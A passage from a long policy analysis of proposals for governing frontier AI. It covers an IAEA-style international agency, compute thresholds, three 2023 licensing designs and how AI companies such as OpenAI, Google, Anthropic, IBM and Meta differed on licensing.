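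This reply partly defends the analogy. But as Hatz notes in summarising *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), chips are not radioactive, so a hidden store of them is harder to find than one of uranium. Falling costs are a bigger difficulty. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million two years later and $1 million after four. An agency that kept its compute threshold fixed would miss the cheaper versions. If it lowered the threshold, as Altman had told Ossoff might be necessary, it would have to monitor more and more developers, including the small ones Altman wanted to spare.

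An inspector also cannot judge how dangerous a model is from the size of its training run. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts in nuclear verification compare physical measurements with objective standards, but no comparable method can reveal AI's harmful outcomes in advance. The agency OpenAI proposed could therefore use chip monitoring only to identify which projects to examine.

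Bookkeeping also fails once a model exists. Unlike nuclear material, a trained model can be copied, because it is a file of numbers, called weights. If a thief copies the weights of Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, the original file stays in place and an inspector will find nothing missing. Belfield would therefore concentrate on the training run, before there is anything to steal, and require strict security afterwards. He noted in 2024 that no AI company reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Security cannot help when a developer deliberately publishes the weights, as open-source projects do.

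Commercial secrecy looks more manageable. Frontier labs guard their methods, and governments might fear that foreign inspectors would spy for their rivals. The nuclear industry had similar worries. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, and Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. For AI, Belfield describes a proposal under which an auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. Baker thought such methods could reduce the problem to a level that countries had accepted in nuclear arms control, if engineers first made them secure and affordable.

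### The consent of the great powers

The politics of the nuclear model would be the hardest part to transfer to AI. The NPT does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) to accept safeguards, though all five have volunteered some of their civilian sites, according to the Arms Control Association. Copying this arrangement exactly for AI would exempt the countries furthest ahead. OpenAI instead wanted an agency that would examine the most advanced projects and leave the rest alone.

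The IAEA needed ratification by 18 countries, including at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, so no single power could prevent its creation. But an AI agency would have little purpose unless both the United States and China joined, because a lab in whichever country stayed out could continue unchecked.

Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, doubted that governments were ready. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), he argued that countries act together only after they agree that a threat is real and what it is. By 1957 the world had seen Hiroshima, while in 2023 nobody had established a credible path by which AI might destroy the world. Afina and Lewis made the same objection and added that talk of catastrophe was distracting people from harms that AI was already causing, particularly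 to minorities and people in developing countries.

Belfield answered that governments already agreed to a remarkable extent that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing new models would provide evidence about the rest. Rivals can also reach agreements. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, observes that the IAEA was founded during a tense phase of the Cold War. However, one study Hatz reviewed concludes that the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China had no comparable understanding about AI in 2023.

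### Researchers' designs for an agency

Others had suggested an AI agency modelled on the IAEA before OpenAI's leaders did. Hatz's review includes a 2021 proposal by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman. But researchers, some of them at frontier labs, worked out much more detail after May 2023. Ho and colleagues included Miles Brundage of OpenAI, whom Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had thanked in their post, and employees of Google DeepMind.

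In July 2023 Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions:

- A commission would assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate.
- A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries to apply them and perhaps check that they did.
- A partnership of governments and companies would give poorer countries access to advanced AI.
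- A joint research project would bring leading scientists together to work on safety.

Only the governance organisation resembles OpenAI's agency, and Ho and colleagues were cautious about that organisation. International bodies usually take a long time to agree on standards, and models that were at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Countries would need a reason to join. More intrusive monitoring would be harder to agree on, so the organisation might have to start with countries reporting on themselves.

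Researchers also disagreed about whom an agency should inspect. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that it should certify countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization checks how governments oversee their airlines. Its staff would examine whether the United States regulated Larkfield properly, without needing to visit the company. If the United States did not, other countries could refuse to import American AI. Belfield preferred an agency more like the IAEA, with auditors who might eventually enter Larkfield's data centre. To support it, he proposed a separate agreement under which only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

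Either penalty would give countries a strong reason to join. It would also create an entry barrier for countries, since a government without the money or expertise to regulate frontier AI could lose access to chips or customers. Hatz notes that such plans risk dividing the world into a club of advanced countries and everyone else, a long-standing criticism of the nuclear system.

### What governments built instead

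The idea soon attracted prominent supporters, including the Pope. On 12 June 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he "would be favourable" to an agency inspired by the IAEA, as Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) reported. He said the alarm about generative AI was loudest among the developers who had designed it, and that the world had to take their warnings seriously. The labs had thus helped put the subject on the UN's agenda. But Guterres added that only member states could create such an agency, as The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* also recorded. He himself could offer a high-level advisory body.

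Other leaders continued to raise the idea. In 2024 a French government commission recommended a World AI Organization that would set binding standards. In an interview, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited the IAEA as a model, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). By the end of 2025, governments had not created an international body with the power to inspect a frontier lab or restrict a model. Altman made his own case to the UN Security Council in 2026.

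Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, national offices for testing models, in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of institutes. Belfield thought this network could grow into an international agency, because institutes that test models in the same way are in effect setting a standard. The network's members were mostly American allies and did not include China. In 2025 the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

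Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish policies stating which risks they would consider severe and how they would respond to them. This was close to the voluntary first step that OpenAI's leaders had proposed. The companies wrote their own policies, and no international inspector checked whether they complied.

The UN chose a body similar to the commission Ho and colleagues had described, which Afina and Lewis had preferred to an agency modelled on the IAEA. Member states agreed on a Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and in August 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI with 40 members. The panel summarises research for governments once a year but does not prescribe policy.

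## What a licence for AI models would have required

When Altman called for licensing in May 2023, he did not specify how a company would apply for a licence or what evidence an official would need to refuse one. Others worked out much of this over the next four months. Microsoft published its design for a licensing system on 25 May, nine days after the Senate hearing. In July a group of researchers, some of whom worked at frontier labs, published a more detailed design, and in September Senators Blumenthal and Hawley released the outline of a law.

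### Three designs

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) endorsed Altman's call for licensing and supported a new regulator to run the system. Its plan followed the layers in which companies build AI products, with applications at the top, models beneath them, and at the bottom the data centres where developers train and run the models. Microsoft thought existing law could mostly handle applications. For example, a bank that may not discriminate when it grants mortgages may not use AI to do so either. Microsoft wanted new licences only for a small number of "highly capable" models and the data centres that served them.

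Microsoft itself would have needed a data-centre licence. It had built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, and OpenAI developed GPT-4 on it. Microsoft wrote that licence holders need not be large cloud companies and that a developer could build its own data centre if it met the standards.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was more cautious. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. The paper argued that frontier models needed special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. Meta, for example, had offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week people had posted the weights on several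 websites. The paper recommended that governments begin with safety standards and reporting duties. Its authors considered licensing justified only for the riskiest AI activities, and feared it would burden the systems of 2023 too heavily.

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The one-page summary from Senator Blumenthal's office proposes an independent body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses like facial recognition. It also includes the right to sue that Hawley had argued for in May. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the framework "a strong and positive step", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023).

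### One licence, from application to revocation

If Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, planned a model large enough to need a licence, Microsoft's plan would require it to notify the regulator before a large training run and to get permission both to train the model and to release it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested conditions for a licence to train. Under these, Larkfield might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, that it kept a register of safety incidents, and that it had assessed the risks of the planned run. Officials could check all of this before the model existed. Such conditions would partly specify the standards "before training" that Altman had mentioned at the hearing.

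Approval at such an early stage is unusual but has precedents. Builders of experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate to test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. The group gave two main reasons for intervening before an AI model's release. Someone might steal or leak the model, or Larkfield might use it internally without ever selling it.

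Larkfield would also have to train the model in a licensed data centre, whose operator would have to meet standards for digital and physical security. Microsoft proposed that the operator also follow a version of the "know your customer" rule, which requires banks to verify their clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. The operator might have to report any customer whose use of computing power looked like a large training run, which could expose Larkfield if it had not applied for a licence.

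Once it had a trained model, Larkfield would test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or evading human control. It would also test how reliably the model did what its users and developers intended. Outside experts would then examine the model themselves. Anderljung and colleagues sorted the possible results into four groups:

1. The tests show that severe harm is extremely unlikely. Larkfield may release the model without further restrictions under the frontier rules.
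2. The tests find no severe risk but leave real uncertainty. Larkfield may release the model but must limit who can obtain the weights and watch closely for trouble, perhaps for 12 months.
3. Some uses are dangerous and others are safe. An assistant might help to design vaccines but also predict which pathogens could escape them. Larkfield may release it with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and a ban on certain uses.
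4. The model poses severe risks that no safeguard can reliably contain. Larkfield may not release it, must guard it against theft and should consider deleting it.

A licensing body that adopted this scheme could therefore grant a licence, refuse it, or attach conditions to it. In the fourth case, it would have clear grounds to refuse.

After release, Larkfield would repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months and before any large update. It would also need to be able to withdraw the model at short notice. For customers such as the hospital, a sudden withdrawal could itself endanger patients. Anderljung and colleagues advised against using a model where quick withdrawal would be dangerous, unless robust safeguards were in place.

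The three designs give the least detail on revocation, a power that Altman had called essential. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a developer would keep its licence only while it complied with the safety standards, and noted that financial regulators commonly withdraw licences. They gave an extreme example of conduct that might justify shutting a company out of the market, in which the company repeatedly released models that helped cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage, while ignoring explicit instructions from the regulator. Neither Microsoft nor the senators set out a procedure for taking a licence away, though American law would require one. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because the Constitution guarantees fair procedure to anyone the state deprives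 of such an interest.

| | Microsoft | Anderljung and colleagues | Blumenthal and Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Developers of highly capable models; operators of the data centres they use | Developers of frontier models, if the risks become severe enough | Developers of models like GPT-4 or of models for high-risk uses |
| When | Before training and before release | Before wide release, possibly also before training | Not stated, but testing must come before release |
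| Where the threshold lies | A compute threshold at first, soon replaced by one based on capability | Undecided; 10^26 training operations is one option | Not stated |
| Evidence | Risk assessments, internal and external tests, security | Compliance with safety standards, including outside scrutiny | Programmes for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting |
| Who decides | A new regulator | Left open | An independent oversight body, which can also audit applicants |
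| Revocation | No procedure | If the developer stops complying | No procedure |

The biggest practical difference is that the senators' framework would probably have required OpenAI to get a licence for GPT-4, which it was already selling. Altman had told the Senate that licensing was not meant for existing models, and Anderljung and colleagues took the same view. By including facial recognition, the senators also applied licensing to particular uses of AI, which was closer to IBM's approach than to Altman's.

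A bill that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced in July 2023 would have required "dominant" online platforms, defined by their numbers of users and their sales, to get a licence. Guha and colleagues objected that a company can launch a transformative model without first having a large market share, since OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

### Thresholds and the falling cost of training

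A developer can estimate whether a planned model will exceed a compute threshold by multiplying its number of parameters by its number of training tokens, then by six. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The six is there because, for each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

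If Larkfield trains a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × 10^12 × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25 operations

This is just under 10^26, the number that Anderljung and colleagues offered as an example and that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used as the threshold for a reporting duty. If Larkfield trained on 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26 and it would need a licence, although the two models might be almost equally capable. The threshold is arbitrary but easy to apply. It also exempts small developers, at least at first, because a training run of that size would have cost around $100 million or more in computing alone at 2023 prices.

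A fixed licensing threshold would become less effective over time, as it would for an international agency. Cheaper chips would let more developers cross it, while better methods would let a developer get the same abilities from fewer operations and stay below it. Between 2012 and 2019, the number of operations needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold. If the number needed to train a language model fell as much, a developer could match a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations, and therefore needed a licence, with about 4.5 × 10^24 operations seven years later. That is less than a twentieth of the threshold, so the developer would not need a licence for an equally dangerous model.

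Developers can also add abilities to a model after its main training run. Larkfield might publish the weights of its 9 × 10^25 model, and another company might train it for a further 2 × 10^25 operations. The total would then exceed 10^26, although neither company had done enough training on its own to need a licence. Anderljung and colleagues suggested some minimal rules for publishing models that used a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold. Such rules would cover cases like this, but they would also extend regulation to many of the open-source developers whom Altman had promised to leave alone. Guha and colleagues noted that better prompts or added software tools can also improve a model substantially after a regulator has classified it.

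One remedy is to lower the threshold automatically. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a formula based on newer models' scores on standard tests, much as American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. They also considered regulating only models likely to be more capable than the best one already shown to be safe. Such a rule would adapt quickly, but nobody can be sure before training whether a new method or better data will make a smaller model more capable than a larger one.

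Microsoft wanted to start with a compute threshold and replace it "in short order" with one based on dangerous capabilities. It later used that idea in its own safety policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), under which it monitors its most capable models for early signs of high-risk capabilities and tests them further if any appear. This approach suits a company examining models it has already built, but not a regulator deciding who may train a model.

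Critics also objected to having a threshold at all. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argued that licensing alone would not provide effective oversight, especially if it covered only efforts above a certain scale. But neither Microsoft nor Anderljung and colleagues proposed relying on licensing alone. Microsoft wanted existing laws to govern applications, and Anderljung and colleagues called for separate action on the harms of current systems.

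### Enforcement and concentration

On 10 June 2023 the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that malicious developers can ignore a licensing law. Governments could watch data centres for large training runs, but they would have to watch more data centres as training got cheaper, and other countries would have to do the same. They concluded that, for any given level of capability, licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

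As evidence, they cited Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models. Its developers had trained it on 384 chips for about two months, which Narayanan and Kapoor estimated would cost less than $1 million. At the lowest hourly rate they quoted for renting chips, training would have cost about $800,000, and at the highest about $2.3 million. A small company could afford either. But all three designs were aimed at more advanced systems. A run of 10^26 operations would have cost perhaps a hundred times as much, so Falcon doesn't show that a developer could build a frontier model cheaply.

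Anderljung and colleagues accepted that their plan relied on frontier training remaining expensive. If millions of people could afford it, they wrote, governments might do better to regulate how people use models and to defend against misuse. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a delay of a few years would help. It would help a great deal if governments used the time to prepare, for instance by making DNA manufacturers screen their orders for dangerous sequences, but otherwise licensing would only postpone the danger.

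Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that licensing would leave advanced AI in the hands of a few companies, which could make it more dangerous. If thousands of applications run on one model, a single security flaw affects them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, it may reject the same person everywhere. A few companies would also have great influence over what chatbots may discuss, and so over what people believe. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred that a varied group of academics, companies and nonprofits build and examine advanced models, because they believed such a group would find more of the flaws.

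The two objections partly conflict, because a licence that developers could easily evade would do little to protect OpenAI from competition, and one that kept competitors out would at least restrict who builds the models. Both objections could hold if law-abiding start-ups gave up while criminals and foreign developers carried on. The public would then have a more concentrated industry and little added safety. How likely this is depends on whether criminals could afford a frontier training run. Few could have in 2023, but the objection about evasion becomes stronger as training costs fall.

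Guha and colleagues described subtler forms of evasion. When the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed a slower chip that stayed under the limit. An AI developer could similarly plan a training run just below the threshold, or adjust a model so that a test missed its dangerous abilities. Some developers might simply move abroad. Anderljung and colleagues proposed regulating which models people in a country may use, wherever the developer is based. A foreign company that wanted American customers would then need an American licence. The rule would be much less effective for models whose weights anyone can download.

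### Standards, staff and the cost of entry

An agency would also need to know what a safe model looks like. Guha and colleagues compared the problem with car safety. Engineers can design a useful crash test because they know how cars usually crash, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know all the ways people will use it, so an official has no typical case to test. Anderljung and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing for a short list of dangerous abilities instead of judging the whole product, though they too lacked finished tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said the government would have to define the key terms in the senators' framework before it could license developers properly.

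Licensing would also have to account for frequent changes. If Larkfield updated its model every month, the regulator would have to decide which updates required a new application. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices get advance approval for a planned range of updates, but this does not cover changes such as using the device on a different group of patients. A general-purpose model is used in a new setting every time someone finds a new use for it, so Guha and colleagues doubted that the FDA's method would transfer easily.

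Delays in approval could also be damaging. The FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review drug applications between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, although researchers found that the agency may have saved time by accepting weaker evidence. Even ten months is long enough for a competitor abroad to release a better model. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) concluded that this kind of approval could suit frontier AI poorly if governments applied it simplistically, partly because the product is hard to define and the harm it might do is deeply uncertain.

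All this work would require experts whom the labs also wanted to hire. Guha and colleagues doubted that the government could recruit and keep enough of them, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that an agency without in-house expertise would be easier to capture. They suggested rotating officials between posts, making them wait before working for companies they had regulated, and consulting a wide range of interest groups. The senators' framework included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the same purpose. These measures could make officials more independent, but a long ban on working for a lab might discourage the best-qualified people from applying.

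The cost of applying for a licence could keep new companies out. Guha and colleagues cited a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, but this includes research and development, so it greatly overstates the cost of approval. For AI, the size of the barrier depends on the cost of training. Suppose tests and audits cost Larkfield $5 million. They would add only 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run, and the price of computing would keep most competitors out. If the same run later cost $10 million, they would add 50%. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that falls over time, which would therefore bring in companies that had to spend a much larger share of their budgets on compliance. Anderljung and colleagues also proposed subsidies for smaller developers but did not estimate their cost.

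Guha and colleagues also questioned whether the model was the right thing to license. They compared ChatGPT's answers about dangerous pathogens with what they found on Wikipedia and judged the two substantially similar. They suggested that tighter control of laboratories and materials might prevent more harm. Their comparison is a poor guide to the much more capable models that followed, but the principle of comparing a model with what people could already do without it still applies. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that principle and would count an ability as dangerous only if the model significantly increased the risk beyond that baseline.

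Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief based on the same research as the article by Guha and colleagues, recommended lighter measures. Developers would report harmful incidents, though such reports, like lawsuits, come only after the harm. Outside auditors would check developers' claims under government oversight. These measures could inform the government about the risks without requiring a large new staff or a "super-regulator" whose powers overlapped with those of existing agencies.

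### The senators' second attempt

Blumenthal had hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. On 29 September 2025, he and Hawley introduced a bill based on evaluating advanced models. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), it would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the Department of Energy in charge of testing them. A company that released a model without taking part would pay $1 million a day.

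The bill settled several questions that the framework had left open by specifying a threshold and a penalty and giving the work to an existing department instead of a new body. But its threshold was a fixed number, with all the weaknesses that Anderljung and colleagues had identified two years earlier.

*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, said the bill would require developers to submit information to the department before deployment, which sounds like registration. Nextgov reported that a developer could not release a model commercially until it met the required safety criteria. If so, officials could refuse permission, and the bill was a form of licensing, although Hawley and Blumenthal did not present it as one. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*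 (2026) noted that federal review was still voluntary under the executive order of June 2026, which called for a 30-day review period.

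## How AI companies divided over licensing in 2023

Microsoft backed Altman's call for licensing, but most other large AI companies did not. Many companies gave their views that summer in written comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an office of the Department of Commerce. NTIA had published 34 questions in April 2023 about how to hold AI developers accountable, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). It received more than 1,400 comments by the 12 June deadline. Nearly all the technology groups accepted some regulation but disagreed about how to regulate, according to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*. OpenAI suggested in its comment that registration and licensing might be necessary for future general-purpose models, Search Engine Journal reported.

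### Google and the existing regulators

Google opposed a "Department of AI". It instead asked for a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, would advise each industry's regulators. Google argued that AI raises different problems in a bank than in a hospital, and that regulators with experience in those fields would handle them better than a new agency writing "upstream rules", according to Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar* (2023).

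Google's *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from May 2023, proposes requiring developers of high-risk systems to document the intended uses and known risks, have independent experts assess them, and disclose the results, with protection for trade secrets. The experts could be "internal or external", so a company could presumably use its own staff. Penalties would be proportionate, and a company would get a reasonable chance to fix its faults.

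Google defined a high-risk system by its intended application, so a general-purpose chatbot might escape the rules even if some users found dangerous uses for it. Senator Hirono had pointed out the same gap in IBM's approach. The Washington Examiner also noted that NIST has no power to enforce rules. Google's plan left enforcement to industry regulators, so NIST's lack of power would matter most for products that no industry regulator covered.

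Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told *The Washington Post* that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would license large language models, though he wanted the government to look "more holistically" at the technology. OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023) summarised his view as support for exploring licences. The two companies were therefore closer on licences than on the agency.

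Some people with no stake in Google also preferred regulating AI by its use. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought AI systems should need some kind of certification before deployment, with a process that depended on what the system was for. She wanted existing agencies to keep their jurisdiction "and assert it". By June 2026 Google itself was suggesting a specialised "frontier AI regulatory organization" in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*.

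### Anthropic's registry and tests

Anthropic wanted the government to know about large training runs before they began. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), a reply to NTIA, proposed a confidential registry and suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, which Anderljung and colleagues also gave as an example a month later. A developer would tell its home government the model's size and type, the computing power, the expected completion date and the names of the people responsible. It would also file a safety plan and its procedures for halting the run.

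This is registration, since the developer would not have to wait for an answer. But Anthropic also wanted the law to require red teaming by outsiders before the release of any advanced model. Once researchers had established a risk threshold, every model would have to be tested against it. A developer could release a model that fell below it. If a model exceeded the threshold and the safeguards were inadequate, the developer would halt deployment and notify regulators, and the next step would be to "determine appropriate safeguards before allowing deployment".

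Anthropic did not ask for licences, either in this comment or in its public summary, *Charting a path to AI accountability*. Whether its plan amounted to licensing for the most dangerous models depends on who would do the "allowing", which it did not specify. The plan would be licensing in effect if a regulator could refuse permission, but a duty to test and report if the developer decided. Anthropic also listed measures for the government to explore, including a registry of advanced chips and "safety verification" of large new training runs. If verification were required before a run, it could easily become a licence to train.

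*Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, compared the public positions of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (including its subsidiary DeepMind). It listed OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of "licensing and/or registration", but combining the two policies hides the main difference between the companies. The comparison is more useful for showing where the companies agreed. All three supported independent evaluation before release and the development of safety standards, though only OpenAI supported a global regulator modelled on the IAEA. The researchers spent nine hours searching for statements and warned that they might have missed some.

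Anthropic wrote that many people outside the labs overestimated how mature AI evaluation was, and that red-teaming talent was "almost exclusively" in private labs. It therefore wanted good outside testers to be available before the law required developers to use them. In the meantime, auditors would rely heavily on the labs' own staff. Anthropic suggested that auditors and companies exchange employees, and acknowledged that this would create conflicts of interest. So compulsory testing could make the government dependent on the companies even without a licensing agency.

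Anthropic and Google also asked for more freedom to cooperate with competitors on safety. Anthropic wanted guidance on what antitrust law allowed, and Google wanted "competition safe harbors", or legal protection for joint safety research. Such cooperation could improve safety, but both companies would also benefit from looser limits on cooperation between rivals.

### IBM's case against licences

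IBM opposed licensing most directly of the large companies. In May, IBM's Montgomery asked the Senate to regulate the uses of AI. In July, IBM told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle", according to Axios (2023). IBM objected that AI products pass through a complex chain of companies and that people's understanding of the risks keeps changing. It wanted the administration to empower "every agency to be an AI agency".

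IBM then made its case publicly in *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*, published in Inquirer Business. The company warned that licensing risked "a form of regulatory capture" and said licences would raise costs, put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and "cement the market power of a few players". IBM, which was more than a century old, could have afforded a licence far more easily than those developers.

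IBM proposed an alternative to licensing: legal liability for companies that develop or use AI irresponsibly. IT-Online also reported that IBM did not want Congress to repeat Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that calling for AI creators to be accountable "doesn't probably make me very popular". He accepted that IBM would face some legal risk.

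But that risk was limited. Krishna pointed out that IBM mainly built models for other companies, which had a financial interest in obeying the law. The article *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI* contrasts these customers with the wide range of people who could use ChatGPT or Meta's Llama 2. IBM was therefore asking for a rule that would probably expose OpenAI and Meta to more lawsuits than IBM. Krishna did not explain how lawmakers should enforce it, and Montgomery had told senators in June that IBM did not want a private right of action.

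### Meta and the defence of open models

On 18 July Meta announced that Llama 2, its latest large language model, would be free for research and commercial use (Confino, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, 2023). Wendy Hall, who had co-chaired a British government review of AI, compared this to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called the comparison "complete hyperbole". He said that the models Meta was releasing were "in many ways … quite stupid", that 350 people had spent several months stress-testing them, and that Llama 2 was safer than any other model on the internet. He also argued that companies were already releasing open models "all the time" (The Irish Times, *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’*, 2023).

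These arguments conflict with Altman's proposal less than they seem to. Altman had said licensing was meant for models more capable than those of 2023, and Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4. If Llama 2 was safe to publish because it was "stupid", that is little evidence about whether Meta should be free to publish a much more capable successor. The point about other companies' releases is a good reason for Meta not to hold back alone, but a licensing law would bind its competitors too.

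Clegg was still cautioning against premature calls for regulation at the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November. He compared fears about AI to past "moral panic" over video games and bicycles (Hogg, 2023). He mainly defended open release and did not set out a detailed alternative to licensing.

In December Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance with Dell, Sony, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and several universities and start-ups. IBM's Darío Gil said its members believed the future of AI would depend on open science and open technologies. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had acknowledged in an interview "near-term and commercial incentives against open source". A company that sells access to a model loses customers if a comparable one is free.

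### Start-ups and investors

Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts models and datasets for download, depended on a large supply of open models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told a House committee in June that the company's mission was to "democratize good machine learning" (Delangue, 2023). He told TIME's Perrigo that the company wanted "more distribution of power" over AI.

Hugging Face's comment to NTIA did not discuss government licences for models, but it warned against rules that would "enshrine the role of a few companies" in shaping AI, and against formal certification that only large companies could afford. Hugging Face was most concerned about the legal work, because a small developer may know its model well but have no lawyers to prove that the model meets a standard. It recommended taking this into account when setting the threshold for certification.

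Hugging Face still wanted some rules. Its policy staff, Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman, wrote that a model "should not be commercially deployed" until someone had evaluated its performance and risks. They wanted a central, public collection of audits, so that small developers could reuse work already done on a model instead of paying for it again. They also thought that rules with enough support for small developers could speed up innovation.

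Others more strongly opposed controls on the models themselves. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that restrictions would deny most people access to the models but would not stop those who could afford to train one or were willing to steal one. It warned that the few with access could become more powerful than any state. This argument is strongest if the restricted models are powerful. If they are not, withholding them does less harm, but there is also less reason to restrict them.

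Scale AI, a start-up that helps other companies train models, told NTIA that some existing rules already covered AI. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, argued in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that big AI companies should be free to build as fast as they could but not to form a government-protected cartel.

### The positions compared

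In the table, a dash means that the company took no clear position in its main proposals.

| Company | Licensing | New US agency | International body | Business model in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For, above a capability threshold | For | For, modelled on the IAEA | Sold access to closed models |
| Microsoft | For, covering models and data centres | For | — | Sold software and cloud computing; invested in OpenAI |
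| Google | Preferred regulation by use, but "not opposed" | Preferred existing regulators | Wanted common approaches based on the work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | Sold advertising and cloud computing; ran a closed chatbot |
| Anthropic | Did not ask for it; wanted registration and compulsory testing | Did not ask for one; wanted a larger role for NIST | Wanted compatible standards across countries | Sold access to closed models |
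| Meta | —; warned against premature regulation | — | — | Sold advertising; gave Llama 2 away |
| IBM | Against | Preferred existing regulators | — | Built AI for other companies |
| Hugging Face | —; warned about the cost of certification | — | — | Hosted models for others to share |

### Did business interest predict the positions?

If companies support licences because licences keep out newcomers, the biggest companies should have supported them most. OpenAI and Microsoft fit this prediction, but they were business partners, so they are weak evidence of a wider pattern. Google could have paid for tests and audits as easily as Microsoft and also had a strong position in AI to protect, yet it preferred the existing regulators. IBM campaigned against licences, and Meta focused on defending open release. Small companies generally disliked heavy rules on models, as the theory predicts, but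 they would also have disliked them if they thought such rules unwise.

A company's attitude to open models is a better guide to its position on licensing. Meta, IBM and Hugging Face promoted open models, and none of them supported licensing. But the companies that kept their models closed disagreed with each other. OpenAI asked for licences, Anthropic for registration and tests, and Google for industry regulators. Axios (2024) grouped Google with Meta as promoters of "more open systems", in contrast to Microsoft and OpenAI. That grouping would help explain Google's position, although its best-known generative AI product in June 2023 was Bard, a closed chatbot.

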